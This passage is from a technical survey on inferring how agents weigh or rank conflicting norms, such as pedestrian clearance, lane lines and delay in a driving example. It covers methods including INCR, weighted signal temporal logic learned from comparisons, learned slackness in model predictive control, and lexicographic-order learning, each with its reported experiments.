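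It matters that the features count violations rather than successes. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this rule whenever the crossing is empty, so an agent rewarded for each success would collect rewards for driving past empty crossings.

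The larger difference between the methods is memory. Standard IRL assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the state before it, the action and the state after it. The norm about signaling before crossing doesn't fit this assumption. Kasenberg (2017) gives the example of rent in an *AI Ethics* blog post: whether you have to pay today depends on whether you have already paid this month. INCR gets this memory from the automata, which store exactly as much of the past as the listed norms require.

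The memory makes the product MDP larger and leaves fewer observations of each state. A thousand trips past the same obstacle may split into 500 with a signal and 500 without, and each further distinction can split them again.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the memory argument on a simulated care robot. The robot was supposed to give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient gave or withdrew consent, each with probability 0.1. The robot's state contained any current signal and whether the robot gave care on the previous step, but no record of earlier signals. The researchers generated 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, ran a standard IRL algorithm on them, and had a robot maximize the learned reward. In each of 500 trials, this robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of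 its steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues blame the lack of memory, but their setup offers another explanation. A robot that has acted correctly so far can work out the last signal from its previous action. It can then repeat that action until a new signal arrives, using only the current state. The IRL algorithm couldn't learn this rule because the researchers gave a separate reward to each of the six states but none to combinations of state and action. In this world the next state depends only on the robot's action and chance, so any such reward makes the same action best in every state. The robot could learn to give care always or never, and either policy would be wrong about half the time. Memory would still help after a mistake, since a robot that copies its last action repeats the mistake until the next signal.

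Their broader argument doesn't depend on this experiment. A defender of IRL can always add the missing fact to the state, such as "the last signal was consent". Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers who know which facts about the past will matter practically know the norm already. Adding the whole history doesn't work either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice. This reply is convincing when the norms are unknown, but it is weaker as an argument for INCR, which starts with a list of norms. An IRL user with the same list could build the same automata and add their states to the MDP.

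They also tested the reverse case, in which the demonstrator follows a reward and the learner infers an LTL norm from the demonstrations. The demonstrator moved around a four-by-four grid where each cell had a random reward, and one move in five went in an unintended direction. In many of the 50 trials, the learner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator by following the norm it had inferred. A norm can therefore be a useful summary of behavior even when the demonstrator wasn't following one, so a good fit is not evidence that the demonstrator has the norm in mind.

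Neither experiment compares the two methods on the same task. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that their norm-inference algorithm could find the consent norm in principle, but they expect the search to take a long time because the formula is complex.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little give a different reason to prefer explicit norms. An agent that has learned only a reward can choose between actions but does not represent conflicts between norms, so it cannot explain that it broke one norm to keep another. INCR at least assigns its weights to formulas that a person can read and dispute.

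### Missing norms and unvisited states

Suppose the driver with weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 also holds a norm against entering the oncoming lane when she can't see ahead, and the observer's list doesn't include it. On a bend, this norm raises the cost of crossing from 6 to 11. Waiting still costs 9 and squeezing past 10, so she now waits about two thirds of the time.

If the observer knows the weight of delay, the extra cost raises the inferred w(L) from 2 to 11/3, or about 3.7, and the fit is perfect. The error appears on a straight road with a clear view, where the observer predicts that she will cross 9% of the time, but she crosses 94% of the time.

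No single value of w(L) fits the demonstrations from both roads, so an observer who saw both could tell that something is missing, but not what. If the observer pools the data, INCR will return a compromise value that describes the driver badly on either road.

The observed policy is undefined in states the demonstrator never visits, and filling them in with random behavior would mean fitting the weights to choices that nobody made. Learning weights instead of copying actions helps, since weights learned on one road can predict behavior on another. But this only works for norms that the demonstrator had a chance to violate. If no available action in the data could have brought the car near a pedestrian, the observed and predicted violations of P are both zero. The gradient for w(P) is then also zero, so the weight stays at its initial value, which a reader could mistake for a learned one.

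### Options the demonstrator didn't have

INCR compares what the demonstrator did with everything the MDP allows, including options she may not have noticed or been able to carry out. Suppose a driver's weights are 4, 2 and 1.5, and her weighted violations total 4 for squeezing past, 6 for crossing and 9 for waiting. She would squeeze past if she realized there was room, but she doesn't, so she crosses. An observer who lists all three options concludes that w(P) is at least 6. More data makes this worse, because each trip adds another apparent refusal to squeeze past and the estimate of w(P) keeps growing.

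An observer who omits the option of squeezing past learns only that w(L) ≤ 2·w(D), which is true. The opposite mistake is to omit an option that the driver considered and rejected. The observer then learns nothing about P, but the conclusion about L and D still holds.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove a general version of this asymmetry. They assume that people always choose the best option they have. A robot that overestimates a person's options can then become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. In their example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup upright, it infers that the person wants to spill coffee.

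Waiting for people to show what else they can do takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly consistent user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore generates the alternatives itself, adding variations of each demonstration that the person could probably have produced, with small random errors, fewer joystick commands or steadier ones. The robot then looks for a reward that makes the real demonstration better than these easier versions. In the coffee task, the easier versions spill more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

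They tested this with ten students, who each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks with a robot arm. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything and one that added only random errors. Participants also preferred it. The study was small, and its tasks were designed so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted, which is the situation the method is meant for.

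Applied to norms, the same approach could overestimate how much people value a norm. A driver who deliberately passes close to pedestrians might still leave more room than a clumsier driver attempting the same maneuver, so the algorithm could infer that she was trying to keep clear of them. Assuming that people were doing their best is safe in the coffee task, but it partly presupposes the answer when the question is how much a driver cares about pedestrians.

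The observer can also be wrong about why someone is demonstrating. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish people who simply pursue their goal from people who choose actions to teach a watching robot. In their example, a robot sees someone stay on the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it were allowed, a teacher would have walked on the grass to show this, so a robot that expects teaching treats staying on the pavement as strong evidence of a ban. The evidence is much weaker if the person was just walking.

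Milli and Dragan prove that treating a teacher as an ordinary actor does no more harm than treating an ordinary actor as a teacher. They found that this also held in data from 60 people who moved through small grids with safe and dangerous tiles, some knowing that a learner would see their demonstration. Even when people were trying to teach, a robot that assumed they weren't was slightly more accurate than one that assumed they were, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what those people want. A close match between observed and predicted behavior, which is what INCR aims for, therefore doesn't guarantee accurate weights.

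### Work since 2018

The Tufts University laboratory where Kasenberg and Scheutz developed INCR has since moved to other problems. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues start with an agent whose rules are already known and have it answer questions in English about why it acted. Kasenberg's list of publications through 2019 includes no further paper on learning weights.

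Scheutz and Little say that the laboratory's earlier methods for learning norms and weights had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. Their replacement has no weights. The learner treats an action as obligatory in a given state if every demonstrator takes it there, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if it has never observed the action. In a simulated supermarket, agents using this method learned to shop without violating any norms.

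This is much faster than searching for weights, but it discards the information INCR was designed to extract. If one driver waits behind the obstacle and another crosses the line, the learner records both actions as permitted in that state. It cannot infer how much delay justifies crossing, or what to do if the delay doubles.

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) keeps a ranking but expresses it through exceptions. The system learns readable rules from expert behavior and its own exploration, and it can add exceptions to rules it learned earlier. For the driver, it might learn to stay in the lane unless an obstacle blocks the lane. The exception shows which norm gives way in that situation, without putting a number on the trade-off.

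## Learning weights in signal temporal logic from comparisons and demonstrations

INCR works with LTL norms. For norms written in STL, weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) adds adjustable weights to STL's robustness score, and an observer can learn these weights from people's judgments about which of two trajectories is better.

### Weights inside a minimum

In ordinary STL, a trajectory's robustness under "P and L" is the smaller of its robustness values under P and under L. WSTL first multiplies each value by a positive weight:

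r(P and L) = min( w(P)·r(P), w(L)·r(L) )

"Or" takes the larger of the weighted values. "Always" and "eventually" have a separate weight for every time step, so a norm can have one weight as the car approaches a pedestrian and another as it passes. When one operator contains another, their weights multiply.

Suppose the road is a little wider, so the driver can get past the obstacle without breaking P (stay at least 1.5 meters from the pedestrian) or L (stay on her side of the line). Passes A and B comply with both norms, but pass C comes within 1.4 meters of the pedestrian. The P and L columns show robustness in meters, and the last three columns show the weighted result.

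| Pass | P | L | w(P) = 1, w(L) = 1 | w(P) = 1, w(L) = 3 | w(P) = 3, w(L) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, A and B tie because each is 0.2 meters from breaking one of the norms. Unequal weights put one of them ahead. C comes last under any positive weights, because its score is negative and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Karagulle and colleagues prove that the weights never change the sign of the score for any WSTL formula, which is called soundness. A learned weighting therefore can't rank a trajectory that violates the formula above one that satisfies it.

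### Ordering as many pairs as possible

Karagulle and colleagues (2023) start with a fixed formula for the traffic rules and look for weights that score the preferred trajectory higher in every pair. If no such weights exist, they look for the ones that order the most pairs correctly. They also prove that searching weights between 0 and 1 is enough. If someone prefers a violating trajectory to a compliant one, no weights can reproduce that choice, so the pair always counts as an error.

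The number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, which rules out plain gradient descent, as it did for INCR. Karagulle and colleagues tried two approximate methods. The first replaces the count, the minimums and the maximums with smooth versions and then uses gradient descent, but it can stop at a local optimum, and heavy smoothing may break the soundness guarantee. The second draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best.

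They tested both with eight participants, aged 25 to 35, in two simulated scenarios, one with a car approaching a stop sign and the other with a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. Each participant judged 50 pairs per scenario. The researchers repeatedly trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15. They compared WSTL with two standard methods: the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the noisy-choice rule to pairs, and a support vector machine, a general-purpose classifier.

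| Method | Stop sign, test accuracy | Pedestrian, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| WSTL, gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to use |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight participants, the differences between the methods are too small to mean much. The participants' inconsistency also limited accuracy. When the researchers asked the stop-sign questions twice, every method did worse on people who changed their answers more often.

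The methods differed much more on safety. For one participant, the researchers trained each method on the 50 original pairs, in which both trajectories were compliant, and then tested it on 100 mixed pairs, each with one compliant and one violating trajectory. Bradley–Terry chose the compliant trajectory 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised these rates to 87% and 100%. WSTL scored 100% both times, but that follows from its soundness and isn't evidence about the participant.

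The participants saw only compliant trajectories, so the study measured how they like a car to follow the rules, and not which rule they would give up first. The stop-sign rule couldn't have had a meaningful weight even otherwise, because it requires a speed of exactly zero. A car can't satisfy an equality by a margin, so every compliant trajectory has a robustness of zero whatever the weights. The researchers replaced this speed condition with a signal that equals plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity otherwise. This lets the other conditions rank the compliant trajectories, but it also makes stopping an absolute requirement.

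### Finding the best weights exactly

In November 2025, Karagulle and colleagues published a method that can show its weights are the best available, which neither approximate method can do. They treat the robustness calculation as a tree. Its leaves are the values of basic conditions at particular times, and each operator above them takes a weighted minimum or maximum. A leaf's value goes through several operators on its way to the top, so the unknown weights multiply one another, which makes the problem difficult.

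The algorithm first prunes branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose a formula requires a quantity to be between 0 and 5 at some point from step 3 to step 5, and its values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2. The robustness values are then −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" takes the largest, and no positive weight can make −1 the largest, so the algorithm removes the branch for step 3 along with its weights. If the trajectory violates the whole formula, the algorithm keeps only the negative branches.

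After pruning, all the remaining values for a trajectory have the same sign, which makes it possible to take logarithms. For positive values,

log(w·r) = log w + log r

Taking logarithms turns the products of weights into sums. Since log r is known from the data, only log w is unknown. Logarithms preserve order, so the same branch determines each minimum or maximum as before. For violating trajectories, the algorithm takes the logarithm of each value's magnitude and swaps minimums with maximums.

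The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are yes/no variables that indicate which branch determines each minimum or maximum and whether each pair is in the right order. Given enough time, standard solvers can find weights and prove that no others order more pairs correctly. Karagulle and colleagues prove that neither pruning nor taking logarithms changes which weights are best.

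### A robot and a Grand Prix

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and a third region within the next ten, while avoiding a square in the middle. They generated ten trajectories from random weights and arranged them in five pairs, with one trajectory preferred in each. They learned one set of weights from these preferences, a second with one preference reversed, and a third with all five reversed. The three sets produced visibly different routes, which shows that the method responds to a single changed preference. This could be a drawback if that preference was a mistake.

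The second experiment used Formula 1 results from Monza, with the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races for training and the 2025 race for testing. The researchers left out 2023, when a false start shortened the race. Their formula for a good performance had five parts: progress through the race, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The weights had to reproduce the finishing order, and accuracy was the share of pairs of cars ranked correctly.

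The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours, so its solutions here may not be optimal. The table compares them with the average result of random sampling.

| Cars and formula | Sampling, training | Solver, training | Sampling, test | Solver, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, five parts | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| All cars, five parts | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
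| Finishers only, no lap times | 86.7% | 93.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 64.7% |

The solver always fit the old races better, but it predicted the new race better in only one of four cases. Without lap times in the formula, it overfit badly when the data included cars that didn't finish or didn't start.

The ranking of the five parts also depended on which cars the data included. Among cars that finished, starting position was the most important part and completed laps the least. With all cars included, lap times came first and completed laps second. Karagulle and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The experiment also predicts race outcomes, which is a different task from learning what someone values.

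### What the weights mean when norms conflict

Karagulle and colleagues interpret each learned weight as the relative importance of one part of the formula. That reading is natural in a weighted sum, where a weight sets the penalty per unit of violation. In a minimum, only one condition at one moment determines the score, so improving anything else leaves the score unchanged. The weights determine which condition that is. This limits the rankings they can produce. In a four-trajectory example from *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026), a minimum of two conditions can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings.

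When norms are joined by "and", a larger weight has opposite effects on compliant and violating trajectories. Pass A gives the pedestrian more room than pass B, so a driver who prefers A seems to care more about P. But A scores higher than B only if w(L) is larger than w(P), because a larger weight on L makes A's small margin from the line limit its score less. Suppose the road then narrows, and the driver must either go one meter over the line or come one meter too close to the pedestrian. Crossing the line scores −w(L) and squeezing past scores −w(P), so squeezing past scores higher when w(L) is larger. The weights learned from her preference for giving the pedestrian more room therefore predict that she will crowd the pedestrian.

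So weights learned only from compliant trajectories, like those in the driving study, poorly predict what someone would do when norms conflict. The observer also needs comparisons between violating trajectories, and a single set of weights may not fit both compliant and violating trajectories.

The safety guarantee doesn't help in a conflict either, because there is no compliant option to rank first. In the original example, each option breaks only one norm, so its weighted minimum is the negative of its weighted sum. The driver therefore crosses under either model with weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 on P, L and D.

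Suppose she can also creep past, which breaks L by 2.5 and D by 3. The weighted sum is 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, worse than the 6 for crossing at normal speed. The weighted minimum is −5, better than the −6 for crossing at normal speed, so under WSTL she creeps past. The delay doesn't affect the minimum because its weighted violation, 4.5, is slightly smaller than the line's, 5.

When some options do comply, the guarantee means that a trajectory that breaks one norm by a centimeter ranks below one that barely satisfies them all, however much people prefer the first. The designers chose this policy in advance, and preference data cannot change it.

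### Ordering norms by how well demonstrators satisfy them

Karagulle and colleagues also propose learning WSTL weights from demonstrations by choosing the weights that maximize the total weighted robustness of the demonstrated trajectories, though neither of their experiments does this. An observer can learn little from this objective alone. If every demonstration complies, raising a weight never lowers the total, so setting every weight to its maximum is always optimal. The observer also needs a penalty on large weights or, better, alternatives to compare the demonstrations with.

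Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, score demonstrations using a priority order that the user supplies. The order is a graph of the robot's specifications, which can be goals as well as norms, with arrows from higher priorities to lower ones. A specification's weight is the total number of specifications minus the number ranked above it. If the order is avoiding obstacles, then reaching the goal, then arriving quickly, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The method then rescales the weights to widen the gaps between them and scores each demonstration by the weighted sum of its robustness values. The robot learns from a reward based on these scores.

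On an eight-by-eight grid with holes to avoid, this method needed 5 demonstrations, some of them flawed, while a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needed 800 optimal ones. The comparison favors the first method, because the user had already specified the goal, what to avoid and which mattered more.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis later tried to learn the order itself in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022). Their algorithm draws an arrow from one specification to another if a demonstration satisfies the first better than the second by more than a small threshold, and it weights the arrow by the size of the gap. Suppose two drives have these robustness values, rescaled so that the norms are comparable.

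| | P (clearance) | L (line) | D (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drive | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second drive | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The first drive gives an arrow of 0.5 from P to L, and the second gives one of 0.2 from L to P. Averaging over the two drives reduces these to 0.25 and 0.1. The algorithm subtracts the smaller from the larger, leaving an arrow of 0.15 from P to L. The arrows between D and the other norms all point to D, so the order is P, L, D. Apart from the effect of the threshold, this amounts to ranking the norms by their average robustness.

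The resulting order can be useful for training robots. The researchers tested it on a simulated industrial robot, using 30 demonstrations, half of which had failed. Robots trained on the learned reward reached the goal in 79% of trials with one training algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for a reward designed by experts.

Average robustness is an unreliable measure of priorities, however, because it mixes how much people care about a norm with how easy the norm is to satisfy. On an empty road, every driver keeps well clear of pedestrians, so P would rank high even for a driver who would sacrifice it first. The method also assumes that at least one demonstration satisfies every specification, and it doesn't require any conflicts.

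Puranic and colleagues compared the learned orders with human judgments in a study of 146 people recruited online. Each participant watched five videos of simulated driving, rated how well the driver kept to the lane center, the speed limit and a safe distance, and ranked these three specifications based on the driving. The average mismatch with the participants' orders, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, was 0.475 for the learned orders, 0.660 for random ones and 0.724 for those from a clustering method. The learned orders thus partly reflected what people saw in the videos, but still differed from the participants' orders in nearly half the positions. Because participants were judging someone else's driving, their rankings don't show which specification they would give up themselves.

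### Learning how far a rule may give way

In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cho and Oh deal directly with conflicts between rules, without using weights. They learn a minimum robustness for each rule, called its slackness, which can change with the situation. A slackness of 0.5 means the car must satisfy the rule by a margin of at least 0.5, while −3 allows it to break the rule by up to 3.

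To learn these limits, the method records the lowest robustness that an expert driver reaches under each rule over the next few time steps. A regression model then predicts this value from features of the situation, such as the distance to other cars. The car repeatedly plans a short way ahead, looking for the trajectory that minimizes its objective function within the predicted limits. If the situation is too unlike the demonstrations for a reliable prediction, the limit is set to zero, so the car must obey the rule.

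Their first scenario closely resembles the running example. An obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-way road with a double yellow line. When an oncoming car was close, the learned slackness for the center line was positive, so the car had to stay in its lane. When the oncoming car was far away or had already passed, the slackness was negative and the car could cross. The researchers manually set the limit for hitting the obstacle to at least zero. A system that only copied the expert's actions, without such a limit, hit the obstacle in one of its runs.

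A single number for the center line could not describe this behavior, because the expert's willingness to cross depended on the traffic. But slackness describes what experts did in similar situations and does not explain the trade-off behind it. If the driver crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6, her slackness for L doesn't show whether she would also cross to avoid a delay of 2.

Averaging causes another problem. Suppose that in the same situation, an expert sometimes waits half a meter from the line and sometimes crosses it by 3 meters to pass an obstacle. If the two are equally common, the average slackness is −1.25, which lets the car break the rule but not by enough to get past. *Diffusion-Guided Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) addresses this with a generative model that samples one plausible set of limits at a time, together with a point for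 the car to aim at. In simulations based on highway recordings, this method reached the end of the road safely more often than a version that enforced every rule strictly. The strict version almost never changed lanes, though that may be partly because the researchers always gave it a target straight ahead.

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) expresses this dependence on the situation as readable rules. It learns from recorded driving which conditions call for which actions, along with thresholds such as the shortest safe time to a collision. The rules can include exceptions, such as exceeding the speed limit to overtake safely. Like slackness, they show when a norm is overridden but don't assign it a weight.

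## Learning a strict priority order from choices

To learn a lexicographic ordering, an observer only has to work out the order of the norms, not how much each one counts. Three norms have just six possible orders, so the observer can check each one against the driver's choices. A list as long as nuTonomy's 15 rules has over a trillion possible orders, too many to check one at a time. But if the choices contain no errors, a simple algorithm finds an order that fits them all.

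### The greedy algorithm

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, approached the problem from psychology. They studied how people might judge which of two German cities is larger by checking one cue at a time, such as whether a city has a team in the national soccer league. As in any lexicographic ordering, the first cue on which the cities differ determines the answer.

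The data are pairs of options, one chosen and one rejected. A norm explains a choice if the chosen option violates it less than the rejected one, and contradicts the choice if the chosen option violates it more. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a norm that contradicts none of the remaining choices, and put it next in the order.
2. Remove the choices it explains.
3. Repeat with the norms and choices that are left.

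If several norms qualify, any of them will do. If none qualifies, Schmitt and Martignon's version takes the norm with the fewest contradictions, so it always returns some order.

The algorithm finds an order that fits every choice whenever one exists. At each stage, it can pick the highest norm in that fitting order that it has not placed yet. It has already placed every norm above this one, and the options in each remaining choice tie on all the placed norms, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed that choice. This norm is therefore the first in the fitting order that could decide any remaining choice, and it can't contradict one, or the order wouldn't fit. The order the algorithm builds also fits, because it removes a choice only when the first norm on which the options differ explains that choice.

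Removing the explained choices is essential. Suppose a driver whose order is P (clearance), L (the line), D (delay) makes these four choices.

| Choice | P | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | explains | contradicts | tie |
| 2 | explains | contradicts | explains |
| 3 | tie | explains | contradicts |
| 4 | tie | explains | explains |

Take-the-best, the heuristic that Schmitt and Martignon compare with their algorithm, ranks each norm by how often it predicts the choice correctly when the options differ on it. P is correct in two choices out of two, D in two out of three and L in two out of four, so take-the-best ranks D above L and gets choice 3 wrong. But L's two contradictions are in choices 1 and 2, which P already decides. The greedy algorithm removes those choices after placing P, and L contradicts none of the remaining ones. Averaging each norm's robustness over all demonstrations, as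 Puranic and colleagues do, can lead to the same mistake.

### Six orders and one crossing

When the driver behind the obstacle crosses the line, she rejects two options.

| Choice | P | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing over waiting | tie | contradicts | explains |
| Crossing over squeezing past | explains | contradicts | tie |

L contradicts both choices, so the algorithm has to start with P or D. If it starts with P, it removes the second choice. L still contradicts the first, so D comes next and the order is P, D, L. If it starts with D, the order is D, P, L. Checking all six orders confirms that only these two fit.

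| Order | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| P, L, D or L, P, D | Waits |
| P, D, L or D, P, L | Crosses the line |
| L, D, P or D, L, P | Squeezes past |

Each option breaks exactly one norm, so the driver always breaks the norm she ranks lowest. One crossing therefore shows that L is last, but not how she ranks P and D. Watching her cross again at the same obstacle adds nothing. The observer needs a conflict between P and D, such as the same obstacle on a road with a crash barrier along the center line. If she waits there, her order is P, D, L, and if she squeezes past, it is D, P, L.

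### Choices that fit no order

A driver with weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 on P, L and D crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6, but waits if the delay is 3. The greedy algorithm places P first, because that explains why the driver refuses to squeeze past in both situations. It still has to fit the driver's choice to cross rather than wait in the first situation, and to wait rather than cross in the second. Ranking L next contradicts the first choice and ranking D next contradicts the second, so no strict order fits.

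The algorithm gets stuck because the driver trades the line against delay, which isn't a mistake on her part. One remedy is to merge L and D into L + c·D, as a rulebook allows for rules of equal rank, while keeping P above both. This fits her choices for any c between 1/2 and 1. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) calls such rankings hierarchical models, with a strict order between levels and a combined score within each level. The ranked classes of Reyes Castro and colleagues have the same structure.

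This remedy doesn't work if the driver crosses nine times and waits once in exactly the same situation. Unless she is indifferent between crossing and waiting, any fixed ranking, weighted or strict, mispredicts at least one of those trips. The observer must then look for the order with the fewest errors.

### Finding the order with the fewest errors

Schmitt and Martignon prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

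To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose every choice is between two options that each break one norm. Each choice can then be drawn as an arrow from the norm the person kept to the norm she broke. A strict order fits the choices if every arrow points from a higher norm to a lower one, which is possible as long as the arrows never form a cycle. If she keeps P over L, L over D, and D over P, the observer must treat at least one of those choices as an error. With many norms and overlapping cycles, finding the smallest set of arrows to discard is a classic NP-complete problem.

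Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an order whose errors stay within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large that multiple is. With n norms, the greedy algorithm makes at most n times the minimum number of errors, and Schmitt and Martignon construct cases where it makes n/2 times the minimum. In one of them, with six norms and six choices, the best order gets four choices right and the greedy algorithm gets none right.

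These are worst cases. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) point out in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* that dynamic programming can solve small problems exactly. The number of errors a norm adds depends on which norms rank above it, but not on their order. For 15 norms, the program can therefore check 32,768 sets of norms instead of over a trillion orders. For 200 norms, even the number of sets is far too large.

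### Voting instead of picking one order

Even without errors, a few choices are usually consistent with many orders, and the greedy algorithm picks one of those orders arbitrarily. After the single crossing, it might return P, D, L and predict with certainty that the driver will wait behind an obstacle next to a crash barrier. The other order consistent with the crossing, D, P, L, predicts that the driver won't wait.

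In *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) predict choices by majority vote among the orders consistent with the data. In one method, model voting, the learner samples these orders and predicts the choice that most of them imply. In the crash-barrier case, the two remaining orders imply different choices, so the method reports a tie. When the choice is between crossing the line and squeezing past, both orders imply that she will cross.

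Their other method, variable voting, adjusts each norm's rank directly instead of listing the orders. Every norm starts at rank 1. For each observed choice, the learner considers only the norms on which the options differ. The best-ranked of these vote, each for the option that violates it less. If the chosen option doesn't win, the norms that voted against it move down a rank. The learner goes through the data repeatedly until the ranks stop changing. For the choice of crossing over waiting, D and L split the vote, so L drops to rank 2. For the choice of crossing over squeezing past, only P now votes, and it votes for crossing. P and D end up tied at the top with L below them, which is all that can be learned from the crossing.

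Yaman and colleagues tested the methods on simulated choices governed by 15 variables, using 2 to 20 choices for training. Both voting methods predicted new choices better on average than the greedy algorithm at every amount of training data. With two training choices, the greedy algorithm's worst runs got only about 30% of predictions right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The worst-case comparison with model voting is a little unfair, because the greedy algorithm was run 200 times and model voting only 10, and more runs make a very bad result more likely.

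Prior knowledge also helps when data are scarce. If the observer knows which three of nine norms are most important, which three come next and which three come last, the number of possible orders falls from over 900,000 to 646, counting orders that leave some norms out. For example, someone studying drivers might assume that safety norms outrank traffic law, which outranks comfort.

Voting solves the problem of too little data, but not of mistaken choices. Yaman and colleagues assume that people may break ties arbitrarily but never choose an option they rank lower, so a single mistake can still eliminate a person's true order.

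### A strict order with noise and tolerance

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, keep the levels of a lexicographic ordering but make the comparison at each level uncertain. Each level i has a reward r_i, a consistency parameter α_i (the smaller it is, the noisier the comparison) and a threshold ε_i, below which a difference tends not to count. The probability that option x is clearly better than option y at level i is

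B_i(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i · (r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i)))

If neither option is clearly better, the level is a tie:

T_i = 1 − B_i(x, y) − B_i(y, x)

The choice passes down a level only after a tie, so the probability of choosing x over y is

B_1 + T_1·B_2 + T_1·T_2·B_3 + …

where every B is B_i(x, y).

Suppose each of the driver's rewards is the negative of its violation score, her priority order is P, L, D, and every level has α = 5 and ε = 0.5. Her only options are to wait, with a delay of 6, or to squeeze past.

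| Clearance violation from squeezing past | Waits | Squeezes past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 82% |

An exact strict order would make her wait both times. Here, a loss of 0.1 is well below the threshold, so P usually counts as a tie. Both options are equally good on L, so the delay then decides in favor of squeezing past. One surprising choice no longer rules out an order. The observer can estimate the rewards, the noise and the thresholds together, using gradient descent to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

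The model also includes the ordinary noisy-choice rule as a special case. If the top level's threshold is zero, the formula rules out ties there, so lower levels never affect the choice. If that level's reward is a weighted sum of norms, the result is a weighted ordering with noise.

Thresholds on differences can also make preferences cyclic. Suppose there is no noise and the driver disregards differences in clearance violation of less than 0.5. Pass A has a clearance violation of 0 and a delay of 6, B has 0.4 and 3, and C has 0.8 and 0. She prefers B to A and C to B, because the clearance differences are too small to count and the delay is shorter. But she prefers A to C, because a difference of 0.8 does count. Neither weights nor an exact strict order can produce this cycle. Wongpiromsarn's tolerances avoid it because they apply to each trajectory's own score, not to the difference between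 two trajectories. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) calls a ranking with thresholds on differences a lexicographic semiorder.

### Cancer treatment and liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues first applied the model to simulated chemotherapy. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above 5, and their second was to shrink the tumor. They followed these priorities half the time and acted at random the other half. The researchers generated 1,000 treatment courses and 1,000 noisy judgments comparing pairs of them, learned a reward from these data with each method, and tested the rewards on 1,000 new judgments.

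| Method | Learns from | Accuracy on new judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered rewards | Judgments | 92.4% |
| One reward | Judgments | 89.1% |
| One reward | Treatment courses | 88.1% |

A treatment policy trained on the ordered rewards beat the clinicians' policy in 71.5% of comparisons. Policies trained on each single reward beat the clinicians' policy in about 66%, and the true optimal policy did so in 75.1%.

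The experiment favors the ordered model in two ways. That same model generated the judgments, and the researchers let the ordered rewards level off above a cap, as the white-cell goal does, but restricted the single reward to a plain weighted sum. Some of the three-point advantage may come from the cap rather than the order. In a control experiment where the true goal was a single weighted sum, the ordered model's extra flexibility barely affected accuracy. Of the two methods that learn from judgments, the one with ordered rewards was 96.9% accurate and the one with a single reward was 97.0% accurate.

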